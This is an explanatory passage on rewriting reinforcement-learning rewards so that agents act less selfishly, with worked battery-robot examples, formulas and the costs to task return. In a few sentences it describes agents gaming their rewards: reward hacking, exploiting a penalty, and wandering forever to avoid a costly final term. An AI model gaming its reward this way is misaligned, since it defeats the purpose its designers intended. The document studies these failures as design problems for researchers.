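# Changing a learning agent's reward to discourage selfish acts, and what it costs in task performance

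## What does it mean to change an agent's reward so that it acts less selfishly?

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in some environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. The designer decides what earns reward. Designers often write a reward that covers the job and little else, so an agent that shares its surroundings with people, animals or other programs can sometimes increase its reward by harming or depriving them. One remedy is to rewrite the reward so that selfish behaviour lowers it, or so that other parties' gains raise it. This change tends to make the agent somewhat less successful at its job.

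### A robot, a person and nine batteries

*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) illustrates the problem with a small simulated world. A robot and a person move around a grid with nine batteries. The robot earns a reward of 1.0 for the first battery it collects, 0.9 for the second, 0.8 for the third, and so on. The person's batteries are counted separately on the same scale, so the last battery is worth only 0.2 to a robot that already has eight, but 1.0 to a person who has none.

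The state is the situation at a given moment, which here consists of where the robot and the person stand, which batteries remain, and how many each has collected. An action is a single move, such as a step to the left. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to every state. An episode is one complete run, after which the world resets to a standard starting state. The survey *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces the interaction between agent and environment to three signals: actions, states and rewards.

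The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. A robot that collects all nine batteries has a return of 1.0 + 0.9 + … + 0.2 = 5.4. Training algorithms usually discount this sum, which means that a reward arriving t steps from now counts for only γ^t of its face value, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, three batteries collected on consecutive steps contribute 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.81 × 0.8, or about 2.46 instead of 2.7. Discounting favours early rewards and keeps the return finite in tasks that never end. The agent's goal is then the policy π with the highest expected return:

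J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The expectation E averages over randomness in the world and in the policy. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats this goal as an instance of the maximum expected utility principle, the rule in decision theory that one should choose the option with the highest average payoff.

The robot starts without knowing which moves lead to reward. In Bussmann and colleagues' method, a neural network estimates the return that would follow each available action. After each move, the algorithm compares the estimate for that move with the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next move, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. Over the first million steps, the share of random moves falls from 100% to 1%, and the robot increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate.

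### Why the robot takes everything

The formula does not include the person's batteries. Taking the ninth battery adds 0.2 to the robot's return, and the person's loss of 1.0 does not affect that return, so the best policy is to take every battery. If the robot stopped at five and the person picked up the other four, the robot would have 4.0 and the person 3.4. By taking all nine, the robot gains 1.4 and the person loses 3.4. These splits are calculated from the reward scale. In the experiment, the simulated person moved at random, and trained robots collected more batteries the more heavily they weighted their own return.

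An agent can act selfishly without a hostile motive. Amodei and colleagues observed in 2016 that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) starts from this passage. An indifferent agent can still cause systematic harm when the harm is useful to it. In a second grid world, Bussmann and colleagues gave a robot one point for every step it stayed operative, while a cat wandered through the same room. Either could disable the other in a collision. The more selfish robots harmed the cat more often, which made survival easier because the cat was the only source of danger.

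Researchers use different names for this behaviour. Bussmann and colleagues call it an unintended side effect, because the robot does its intended job but causes collateral damage that the designer failed to list. They distinguish this from reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the written reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) uses "reward hacking" for both, including when an agent kills harmless creatures for points. The narrower usage is more helpful here because a penalty for harm is itself part of the written reward, so an agent can hack it too.

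### Selfish acts and changes to the reward

An act is selfish if it raises the agent's own task return at another's expense. The task return is the sum of the task reward, which is the agent's original reward for doing its job, without any added penalty or bonus. A robot that bumps into the cat and gains nothing has done harm but has not acted selfishly. Picking up a battery that nobody else would have reached is not selfish either, because the robot gains at no one's expense.

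A designer has to check whether a forbidden act actually increases the agent's reward. Singh and colleagues worked in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights off creatures. They listed three forbidden acts: killing harmless animals, cutting more than eight units of wood in an episode, and killing a hostile creature more than five tiles away. An agent trained on the game's own reward killed a harmless animal in 95% of episodes and exceeded the wood limit by about five units, but it struck distant enemies only about 14 times per million steps. Since the agent rarely broke the rule on distant enemies even without a changed reward, obeying that rule is weak evidence that a training method works.

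A prosocial reward modification changes the reward to penalise selfish acts or give weight to others' outcomes. The designer might use a detector, which is code that checks for listed acts, and deduct a fixed amount each time it registers one. Or the designer might multiply the person's gains by a number, called the social weight, and add the result to the robot's reward. Either way, the robot can still take every action, but the ninth battery earns the robot less reward than before.

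A shield, by contrast, is separate software that blocks forbidden actions before they take effect, so a shielded robot leaves four batteries behind whatever its policy would otherwise do. This gives a stronger guarantee than any penalty can, provided the shield detects the act. Singh and colleagues object that safety then depends on the shield rather than the agent, and the robot may take the sixth battery if the shield is removed. Reflecting this concern, they tested every trained agent in a version of the game where the detector counted violations but deducted nothing and never intervened. Any remaining restraint therefore came from the policy. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, add that rules written in advance tend to fail in unforeseen situations, though they would still keep a hard filter for non-negotiable limits and let learned policies handle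 the rest.

A designer can also change what the agent learns from, for instance by using inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. The designer then doesn't have to write the penalty by hand, but has the difficult task of finding demonstrators whose behaviour is worth copying.

These approaches overlap. In one method that Singh and colleagues tested, the designer sets a cap on average violations, and the algorithm raises or lowers a penalty until the agent stays within the cap. The cap is stated as a constraint, but the algorithm enforces it by changing the reward. Bussmann and colleagues left the reward alone and instead altered the robot's estimate of future return, mixing in what it would expect to earn in the other party's place. They describe the result as maximising an estimate of both parties' combined rewards, which is close to a social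 weight in practice.

### Two measures, and the trouble with the modified reward

An agent with a modified reward should be judged on its task return and, separately, on the harm it does to others. Harm can be measured by counting violations, which are events that the detector registers as selfish or harmful, or by the other party's return. The modified reward itself is a poor guide to the agent's performance on these measures, even though it is what the agent is trying to increase.

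Suppose the designer of the battery robot counts each battery it collects after the fifth as a violation, and the person collects whatever the robot leaves. The table shows the results of deducting 0.1 per violation and of deducting 1.

| Batteries the robot takes | Task return | Violations | Person's return | Modified return, deduction 0.1 | Modified return, deduction 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
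| 5 | 4.0 | 0 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 1 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 5.4 | 4 | 0 | 5.0 | 1.4 |

Before any change, the robot takes nine batteries and its training chart levels off at 5.4. With the deduction of 1, the robot learns to stop at five and the chart levels off at 4.0. Anyone watching only the chart would conclude that the robot had got worse, although the person has gone from nothing to 3.4. With the deduction of 0.1, a half-trained robot that takes six batteries scores 4.4. With practice it takes all nine and scores 5.0, because even the last battery is worth more than 0.1. Its score has risen while its violations have gone from one to four. The bottom row shows that taking all nine batteries scores 5.0 under the deduction of 0.1 but 1.4 under the deduction of 1, so modified returns cannot be used to rank two designs with different penalties.

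The distortion can be much larger in a real experiment. Singh and colleagues deducted 10 points per violation in a game where the unrestricted agent earned about 37. Five units of excess wood would lower that score to roughly −13, even if the agent played just as well.

Adding the parties' returns together also hides how a loss is divided between them. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues simulated two workers that shared one key to a factory, and trained the first with increasing weight on the second's reward. With little or no weight, the first worker left with the key and scored −24, while the second was stranded and scored −123. With more weight, the first returned the key on its way out, and they scored −25 and −33. With still more, it let the second go first, and they scored −33 and −25. The total is −58 in both of the last two cases, so a designer who saw only the total would not know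 that the first worker does noticeably worse in the final one. Ghasemi and Crowley argue more generally that combining several values into a single number hides the trade-offs between them.

To measure harm, Singh and colleagues counted every death, because Craftax's built-in flags record only the first kill of each type of creature in an episode. With those flags, an agent that killed ten cows would look the same as one that killed a single cow. They also argue against relying on averages. One violation in each of ten episodes has the same mean as ten violations in one episode and none in the other nine, but good conduct in those nine doesn't help the creatures killed in the tenth. They accept the mean as the right statistic when harms offset one another over time, as with a limit on average power use.

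### The trade-off curve

The trade-off curve shows the highest task return a designer can get at each level of harm. For the battery robot, the best task return is 4.0 with no violations, 4.5 with one, 4.9 with two, 5.2 with three and 5.4 with four. Each extra violation adds less task return than the one before. Full compliance lowers the best task return by 1.4, from 5.4 for the best unrestricted policy to 4.0 for the best policy without violations.

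Ghasemi and Crowley define such a curve, the Pareto front, in the standard way, as the set of policies that no other policy dominates. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A clumsy robot that collects three batteries while the person also finds only three sits below the curve, since the five-and-four split would leave both better off. A low score after a reward change may therefore reflect poor training as much as restraint. Comparing several training methods at the same level of harm helps to distinguish the two. In Craftax, all four methods that Singh and colleagues compared fell on the same curve, which suggests that the lower scores came from the game rather than from poor training.

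The shape of the curve also depends on how the designer measures harm. A robot that takes three batteries and leaves six has no violations and a task return of 2.7, well short of the 4.0 it could have had. But if harm is measured by the person's return, which is now 4.5, the robot gives up no more task return than it must to leave the person that much. In the factory world, the curve is very steep at the start because giving up one point of the first worker's return prevented a loss of 90 for the second. When the other parties are also learning, their responses can move the curve.

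### Where the work comes from

Work on changing an agent's reward to make it less selfish draws on three lines of research. Machine ethics studies how to make autonomous systems behave acceptably, and *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) traces the field's rapid growth to a 2006 workshop. Research on side effects comes from AI safety. Several of its methods penalise an agent for disturbing its surroundings or reducing its own future options, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues adapted that idea to consider the options and welfare of others. Research on cooperation among learning agents provides the settings in which several agents share a resource or a task.

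The 2024 review by Vishwanath and colleagues is the best overview of the overlap between reinforcement learning and machine ethics, though its paper counts are inconsistent. They searched seven databases, found 605 papers, and kept 62 according to their introduction but 48 according to their methods. Publications climbed from 2020 and peaked in 2023. Changing the reward was the most common approach, with 22 papers listed against 8 that changed the policy directly, although some papers appear under more than one heading. Researchers mostly framed ethics as an extra objective beside the task, as a constraint on it, or as the benefit of a group of agents. Apart from problems about sharing resources fairly, few teams used the same test settings, and they generally compared their agents with baselines that had no ethical component. This makes it hard to compare losses in task performance across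 studies.

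## In what ways can the reward be changed?

A prosocial modification replaces the task reward r with a modified reward r′, which the agent learns to increase. Designs differ in what they add to r, and so in how much the designer or the agent must know about other parties. The ninth battery is a test case for each design. It is worth 0.2 to a robot that has the other eight and 1.0 to the person, who will pick it up if the robot leaves it.

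### Deducting points for listed acts

The event penalty is the simplest design:

r′ = r − p × n

Here n is the number of violations the detector registers on that step, and p is the fixed deduction for each. If the designer lists taking the ninth battery as a violation and sets p = 1, the robot earns 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 by taking it and 0 by leaving it. Singh and colleagues set p = 10 in Craftax. In *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark of simulated moral dilemmas, occupying a landmark for the first time adds 100 points, a new harm to an agent subtracts 100, and an ordinary step subtracts 0.1, so one harm subtracts as much as 1,000 steps of delay.

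The designer must also decide what happens after a violation. Singh and colleagues built three versions: the episode continues, the first violation ends it, or it ends once the total deduction passes 30, which happens on the fourth violation. Ending the episode is a further penalty, because the agent loses whatever it would have earned later. With a deduction of 10 points per violation, an agent that expects to earn another 20 loses 30 if the violation ends the episode, but only 10 if it commits the violation on the final step. The deterrent therefore weakens as the episode nears its end. In a task where the agent loses points on every remaining step, ending the episode early would benefit it.

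An event penalty needs a list of harmful acts and a detector for them, but no knowledge of what other parties want. It doesn't penalize harmful acts that are missing from the list or that the detector misses. In Craftax, the detector missed a kill if a new creature appeared in the dead one's slot within the same step. The training penalty was also the same 10 points whether the agent killed one or two creatures in a step.

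### Adding other parties' rewards

A designer can avoid the list by adding the other party's reward, multiplied by the social weight w:

r′ = r + w × r_other

With w = 0.5, leaving the ninth battery earns the robot 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5, and taking it earns 0.2. Any act that lowers the person's reward now counts against the robot, including acts the designer never thought of, and helping the person adds to the robot's reward.

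This is difficult because someone has to know the person's reward. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Designing Non-greedy Reinforcement Learning Agents with Diminishing Reward Shaping*, object that making every agent's reward visible to every other could take a lot of resources in practice. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues relax the requirement. Their agent uses a probability distribution over each party's possible reward functions and adds the expected reward, with a separate weight for each party. They still assume that the other parties follow fixed policies while the agent learns, and they concede that parties may receive rewards on very different scales. A party whose rewards run into the hundreds will outweigh one whose rewards are fractions of a point unless the weights correct for it, and the right correction is hard to determine.

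Some researchers express the balance as an angle θ, an idea they take from work on social value orientation in psychology:

r′ = cos θ × r + sin θ × r_other

*RACE-SM* (2024), a paper on automated cars merging onto a main road, traces the idea to a ring that Griesinger and colleagues proposed for describing how people divide resources. At 0° the agent counts only its own reward, at 45° it counts both equally, and at 90° it counts only the other's. At a negative angle, the agent gains when the other loses. At 30°, taking the ninth battery is worth 0.87 × 0.2 = 0.17 to the robot and leaving it is worth 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5. *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (2024) applies the same formula to costs that two players try to minimise. For more than two agents, *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) sets r_other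 to the average reward of all the others.

For angles between 0° and 90°, using the angle is equivalent to using a social weight of w = tan θ. Dividing the formula by cos θ gives r + tan θ × r_other, and dividing every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. An angle of 45° therefore corresponds to w = 1 and an angle of 30° to w = 0.58. The angle can also represent complete selflessness, at 90°, which no finite w can. If the designer also adds an event penalty, cos θ affects its relative size because it shrinks the task reward. At 60° the task reward is halved, so the same penalty counts twice as much against it.

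*Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) uses the angle differently, as a target for how the rewards should be split:

r′ = r − w × |θ_target − θ_observed|

The tangent of the observed angle is the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. If the robot earns 0.9 and the person 0.3, the observed angle is 18°, which is 27° (0.46 radians) short of a 45° target. With w = 0.5, the robot loses 0.23. Rewards of 9 and 3 would produce the same deduction, because the angle depends only on the ratio of the rewards. The robot also loses as much reward when the person does better than the target split as when the person does correspondingly worse.

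*Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) notes that this formula uses only the group's rewards, not the state of the world or the agent's own action. The robot therefore receives the same penalty whether it took the person's battery or the person failed to find one.

### Penalising unequal outcomes

An agent that shares in everyone's reward can do little and still collect the proceeds of others' work, which researchers call the lazy agent problem. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, cite it as a reason not to train every agent on the group's total. They instead adapted a model from behavioural economics in which each of N agents keeps its own reward but dislikes gaps between itself and the others:

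r′ᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N−1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Each sum runs over all the other agents j. The α term penalizes an agent for having less than others, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy. The β term penalizes it for having more, which they compare to guilt. Only the β term directly discourages selfish acts by an agent that is already ahead.

In the battery world, a robot with eight batteries has 5.2 points and the person has 1.0, a gap of 4.2. If the robot takes the ninth battery, it has 5.4 and the person has 0. With β = 0.05, the formula changes the robot's total to 4.99 for leaving the ninth battery and 5.13 for taking it, so the robot takes it. With β = 0.2, the totals are 4.36 and 4.32, so the robot leaves it. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05, in games where several agents learned at once and could fine one another.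 Other agents' envy could account for much of the restraint on a selfish agent in those games.

The economic model covers games with a single payoff, whereas a learning agent receives rewards on many separate steps. If two agents take turns picking apples, one is always ahead on any given step even though they share equally. Hughes and colleagues therefore replaced each reward in the comparison with a running total that fades:

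eⱼ(now) = γλ × eⱼ(one step ago) + rⱼ(now)

The number λ sets how fast old rewards fade. With γλ = 0.9, two agents that pick an apple on alternate steps settle at running totals of about 5.3 and 4.7, so the measured gap between them is about 0.5 instead of 1.

The formula requires every agent to observe every other agent's running total. It also penalises differences between those totals rather than harm, so an agent can reduce its guilt penalty by discarding its own gains and its envy penalty by making others worse off. Both penalties are zero when everyone is equally deprived. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines a fairness preference with social value orientation, which also gives weight to how much others receive.

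A simpler fairness design multiplies the task reward by a measure of equality. Bussmann and colleagues used one as a comparison for their own method in the battery world:

r′ = r × 2 × min(R, H) / (R + H)

R and H are the robot's and the person's totals so far. With totals of 4.0 and 3.4, the multiplier is 0.92. While the person's total is zero, the multiplier is also zero, so the robot earns nothing for any battery, even one the person could never have reached.

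### Counting what others can still earn

Some harm appears only after the agent has finished, as with the factory worker who left with the only key. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues therefore add a term on the step that ends the agent's episode:

r′ = c₁ × r + γ × c₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

On all earlier steps, r′ is c₁ × r. V is a value function, which gives the return some party can expect from the final state s′, and P(V) is the probability that V is the right function. The different V's may describe different people, several guesses about one person, or the combined prospects of a group. c₁ and c₂ are the caring coefficients. When c₁ = 1, c₂ is a social weight on others' future returns.

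Averaging over the V's lets one party's gain offset another's loss. The worst-case version replaces the sum with the smallest V(s′) that has any chance of being right. The "no worse than before" version keeps the sum but replaces V(s′) with min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the agent's starting state. The agent then loses reward for making a party worse off but gains nothing for making it better off.

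Suppose a robot can move a tool or leave it where it was. Two people are equally likely to need the tool next. If the robot leaves the tool alone, either can expect a return of −10. If it moves the tool, one can expect −4 and the other −14.

| What the final term counts | Tool left alone | Tool moved |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −10 | −9 |
| Worst case | −10 | −14 |
| No worse than before | −10 | −12 |

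Moving the tool scores higher under the average, but leaving it scores higher under both other versions. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues found the same kind of split in a small world where agents shared a doll. The "no worse than before" rule still permits some harm, because an agent can damage a party's prospects and then do just enough good to restore them. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also describe a version for named individuals that counts only the party with the lowest weighted expected return, following the idea that a society should be judged by its worst-off member.

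A final term of this kind can give the agent a reason never to finish. Suppose that each step has a reward of −1, γ is 0.9, c₂ is 1, and the next person can expect −33. Finishing now gives the agent −1 − 0.9 × 33, or about −31, while wandering forever gives it −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − …, which adds up to −10. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and the agent can finish from any state, since the total reward for wandering forever then falls without limit.

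This term is hard to use because the designer needs estimates of how well others will do from each possible final state, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open where realistic estimates would come from. The term also assumes that others act after the agent has finished. That roughly fits a household robot that works while the residents are out, but not one that shares the kitchen with them.

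### Swapping places with the other party

Bussmann and colleagues avoid asking for anyone else's rewards by reusing the robot's own. Their method, Empathic DQN, keeps the robot's original network, called a deep Q-network and written Q(s, a) for action a in state s. A second network, Q_emp, learns a mixture of the robot's own prospects and those it would have in the other party's place, and the robot acts on that one. Each move involves the following steps:

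1. The algorithm computes Q_emp(s, a) for every available action and takes the action with the highest value, apart from occasional random moves.
2. It records the reward r and the next state s′.
3. It locates the other party and constructs a swapped state s″, in which the robot has the other party's position and the other party has the robot's.
4. It stores the move in a memory of the latest 500,000 moves and draws a random batch of 32 from that memory.
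5. For each move in the batch it computes a selfish target, y = r + γ × max Q̂(s′, a′), and adjusts Q(s, a) towards y. The maximum is over the next actions a′, and Q̂ is a copy of Q that the algorithm refreshes only every 10,000 steps, to keep the targets stable.
6. It computes an empathic target, y_emp = b × y + (1 − b) × γ × max Q̂(s″, a′), and adjusts Q_emp(s, a) towards y_emp.

The number b measures how selfish the robot is. At b = 1 the method reduces to an ordinary deep Q-network, and at b = 0.5 it weights the two parties equally.

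In this example, b = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and the person is one move from the ninth battery. If the robot takes the battery, the selfish target is 0.2, the swapped state is worth nothing, and the empathic target is 0.1. If it holds back, it could still take the battery on its next move, so the selfish target is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. In the swapped state, the robot would have no batteries and one within reach, worth 1.0. The empathic target is 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.54, which is higher than 0.1, so the robot holds back.

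Both maxima come from the selfish network, so Q_emp rates each move as though the robot, and its stand-in for the other party, would behave selfishly from the next step on. It may therefore underrate a considerate act that helps only if the robot remains considerate for several moves.

Bussmann and colleagues' robot also needed information that a real one would lack. Hand-written code constructed the swapped state, including what the robot would observe from the cat's position, even when the cat was out of view. The method covers one other party and works only if that party's rewards resemble the robot's own. For example, physical damage is bad for both the robot and the cat, but plugging into a wall socket is good only for the robot. Bussmann and colleagues suggest a cautious variant that projects only negative rewards onto others, and they expect the other party will need a way to signal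 when the projection is wrong.

### Making repeated gains worth less

Sun and colleagues' own design requires no information about others at all. The agent adds up the task reward it has received over the last W steps, a sum called I, and a function F of that sum scales down its next reward:

r′ = r × F(I)

They tried three functions, each with a setting τ. The exponential version multiplies the reward by e^(−I/τ). The step version leaves the reward unchanged until I exceeds τ, then sets it to zero. The negative step version sets it to −1 instead. With τ = 2, an agent that has collected three apples within the window would get 0.22, 0 or −1 for a fourth. The agent also observes I as part of its state, so it can learn when an apple will be worth collecting.

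Sun and colleagues tested the design in two grid games, apple gathering and prey hunting. The agents moved at different speeds, and in the two-player games the stronger agent moved two squares for each one the weaker agent moved. The stronger agent took most of the resources under the original reward, but changing the reward significantly increased the weaker agent's share. Three-player versions of the apple game gave similar results. The total collected tended to fall with the change, because new apples and prey appeared only after an agent had taken the old ones. Sun and colleagues preferred the step version because it worked over a wider range of τ. They also report that raising τ generally made the stronger agent less greedy under both step versions, which is puzzling, since a higher τ lets it collect more before the reward stops.

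The stronger agent left some apples for the weaker one when apples reappeared often, but its behaviour hardly changed when they were scarce. Sun and colleagues intended this, as they wanted an agent to hold back only once it had enough. This is a drawback for a designer concerned with deprivation, because the weaker agent loses the protection during scarcity, when it needs it most.

The formula does not depend on whether the agent's gain harms anyone else. An agent alone in an orchard would also slow down, and the first selfish act in any window earns its full reward however much harm it does. A smaller positive reward may also fail to stop an agent when no other action earns more. In the battery world, the task reward already shrinks with each battery, and the robot still takes all nine.

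### Penalising departures from human conduct

The remaining design uses recorded human behaviour to determine what counts as wrong. Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, assume that most people behave ethically most of the time, whatever they are doing. A shopping robot could then learn manners from recordings of people walking around a commercial district, which are easier to collect than recordings of expert shoppers. Inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, requires recordings of people pursuing the robot's own goal.

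The method converts the recordings into a human policy, P_H(a|s), the estimated probability that action a is the right one in state s:

P_H(a|s) ∝ C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

Δ(a) is the number of times people chose a in that state, minus the average over all actions there. C is the designer's confidence in the recordings, which Wu and Lin set at 0.95. The method then compares the human policy with the agent's current policy, P_Q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The agent's reward becomes r′ = r + H, where H is:

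- −c_n × D if the agent is more likely than people to choose the action and people almost never choose it (P_H is below a low threshold)
- +c_p × D if the agent is less likely than people to choose the action and people nearly always choose it (P_H is above a high threshold)
- 0 otherwise

Suppose an agent pushes through a queue with probability 0.6 and walks around it with probability 0.4, while the human policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95. D is then 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.05) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.95), or about 1.15. If 0.05 is below the low threshold and c_n = 2, the agent loses 2.3 points for pushing through.

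Wu and Lin tested the method in three small worlds. In the first, a robot crossed a 10 × 10 room to fetch milk, with a reward of 20 for the milk and −1 for every other step. The room contained 16 babies, five of them crying. Entering a crying baby's square soothed it, and entering a quiet baby's square hurt it. Neither affected the task reward, and 48,620 routes tied for shortest at 18 steps. With the modified reward, the robot crossed fewer quiet babies and soothed more crying ones than the ordinary agent did. It also soothed more than the simulated people in its data. The modified reward did not significantly affect how quickly the robot learned the task.

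The other two worlds involved driving. The task reward deducted 20 for a collision and added 0.5 for driving straight. In one world, the agent hit far fewer injured cats than the ordinary agent did, with no significant difference in task return or collisions. In the other, it had to rescue elderly people stranded in traffic by driving to them. It rescued many more than the ordinary agent and had a similar number of collisions, but its task return was slightly lower because reaching people required extra lane changes.

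None of these results involves a real person. Wu and Lin generated the "human" data from random walks that followed rules they had written, such as avoiding quiet babies with probability 0.95. In the first driving world, the simulated people put sparing cats ahead of avoiding collisions, so the data reflected the designers' own priorities. The experiments show that the method can recover a known rule from noisy examples, but not that recordings of real crowds contain the rules a designer wants.

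The formula for the human policy can also exaggerate how often people choose the more common action. If people in some state chose one of two actions three times and the other once, the formula gives the common action a probability of 99.7%. An unusual but harmless choice can therefore look like something people never do, and the agent would lose reward for it. To prevent this, Wu and Lin rely on recordings of people with many different goals, so the data must cover each state well.

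### Why the change has to alter the best policy

All these designs risk changing the agent's behaviour in ways the designer did not want. While studying how to speed up learning with extra rewards for progress, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified an addition to the reward that is guaranteed to leave the task intact. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, explains their result through the example of a bicycle that must reach a goal. The agent loses 1 point for each move, and a designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction. Moving forward now earns 2 points and moving back loses 1, so the agent gains a point each time it goes forward and back, and it earns more by circling than by reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had found this behaviour in a bicycle simulation in 1998, where the agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its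 starting point.

Potential-based shaping prevents such loops. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the change in potential to each reward:

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The bicycle now gains 3 for moving forward and loses 3 for moving back, so a loop earns nothing extra. Without discounting, the additions over an episode of T steps are:

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})) = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

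Each intermediate potential appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last potentials remain. With discounting, the same cancellation leaves γ^T × Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the final state has a potential of zero, every policy's return changes by −Φ(s₀), regardless of what the agent does, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Because of that guarantee, a designer can't use a potential to stop a selfish act that is optimal under the original reward. Suppose the battery robot's designer sets the potential to the number of batteries still on the grid, to discourage the robot from emptying it. The robot then loses 1 point for each battery that disappears. If it takes all nine, it scores 5.4 − 9 = −3.6. If it takes five and the person takes the other four, all nine are still gone, and the robot scores 4.0 − 9 = −5.0. If nobody takes those four, the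 robot again scores −5.0, because the potential falls from 4 to 0 when the episode ends. Taking all nine is still better by 1.4 points, as it was before the designer added the potential.

The same holds for any change that preserves the set of optimal policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising all such changes, and none of them can make a selfish act suboptimal if it was part of every optimal policy. A prosocial modification must therefore change which policies are optimal, even when considerate behaviour doesn't reduce task return. For example, if some of the 48,620 shortest routes to the milk avoid every quiet baby, the robot can take one of them without losing task return. But the reward still has to favour those routes over the others, and potential-based shaping leaves all the shortest routes tied.

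The caring coefficients avoid the cancellation because their extra term depends on the state in which the agent finishes, and no later term subtracts it. A designer can still add potential-based shaping to a prosocial reward to speed up learning, since it doesn't change which policy is best under that reward, but the shaping terms have to remain a plain sum. In their hunting game, Sun and colleagues added a potential for closeness to the prey and then multiplied the whole reward by F(I), so the terms no longer cancel in general. The 1999 proof also covers only a single agent in a Markov decision process, as Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) note, so a world with several learning agents needs a separate proof.

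## How does the size of the change affect what the agent does?

Most of these designs weight the prosocial term by a number, such as the social weight w or the deduction p. Raising that number makes considerate behaviour more rewarding relative to selfish behaviour, and under fairly strict conditions it never leads to more harm. But the agent's behaviour doesn't change smoothly as the number rises, and an agent with a large weight may give up almost everything for a small overall gain.

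### Why a larger weight can't increase harm

The agent picks the policy with the highest T − wH, where T is the policy's expected task return, H is the expected harm it does, and w is the weight on harm. If harm is the number of violations, w is the deduction for each one. If harm is the negative of the other party's return, the agent maximizes the task return plus w times the other party's return.

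Take two weights, w₁ < w₂, and suppose that policy 1 is best at w₁ and policy 2 is best at w₂. Each policy scores at least as well as the other at its own weight:

T₁ − w₁H₁ ≥ T₂ − w₁H₂

T₂ − w₂H₂ ≥ T₁ − w₂H₁

Adding the two lines cancels the task returns and leaves:

(w₂ − w₁)(H₁ − H₂) ≥ 0

Since w₂ is larger than w₁, H₁ must be at least as large as H₂, so the larger weight doesn't increase harm. The first line rearranges to T₁ − T₂ ≥ w₁(H₁ − H₂). If w₁ isn't negative, the right-hand side is at least zero, so the larger weight doesn't raise task return either.

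The proof assumes that the agent chooses from the same policies at both weights, and that each policy's T and H stay the same. Some penalties break this assumption. For example, one version of the Craftax penalty ends the episode once the total deduction passes 30. Doubling the deduction from 10 to 20 would end the episode at the second violation instead of the fourth, which changes the task return and harm of any policy that commits several violations.

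The proof also covers only the harm that w multiplies, so raising w can leave other agents worse off. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues simulated three agents walking to an exit, where the shortest path crossed a garden belonging to the second agent. The owner lost 20 points whenever someone walked through. The first agent crossed the garden when the owner's reward had no weight, and walked around it when the weight was 1. With a weight of 10, it spent 50 points on a fence, which kept everyone out but forced the third agent to take the longer path.

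Training finds the best policy only approximately, so when two deductions are close in size, the larger one can end up with more violations. Suppose the battery robot's training always ends within 0.1 of the best possible score. With a deduction of 0.25 per violation, taking eight batteries is best and scores 4.45, while taking seven scores 4.40. With a deduction of 0.28, taking eight is still best and scores 4.36, while taking nine scores 4.28. If training produced the seven-battery robot under the smaller deduction and the nine-battery robot under the larger one, the larger deduction would appear to have raised violations from two to four.

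If each policy's score is within ε of the best score, raising the deduction from w₁ to w₂ can increase harm by at most 2ε/(w₂ − w₁), which follows from adding the two inequalities as before. For ε = 0.1 and deductions of 0.1 and 1, that limit is about 0.22 violations. A designer comparing two very different deductions can therefore be fairly confident about which one produces less harm, provided that training gets reasonably close to the best score.

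Finally, the other parties must follow fixed policies. They can react to the agent, for instance by waiting for a key, but the rule behind their reactions must stay the same when the designer changes the weight. If they are learning too, neither conclusion is guaranteed.

### Why behaviour changes in jumps

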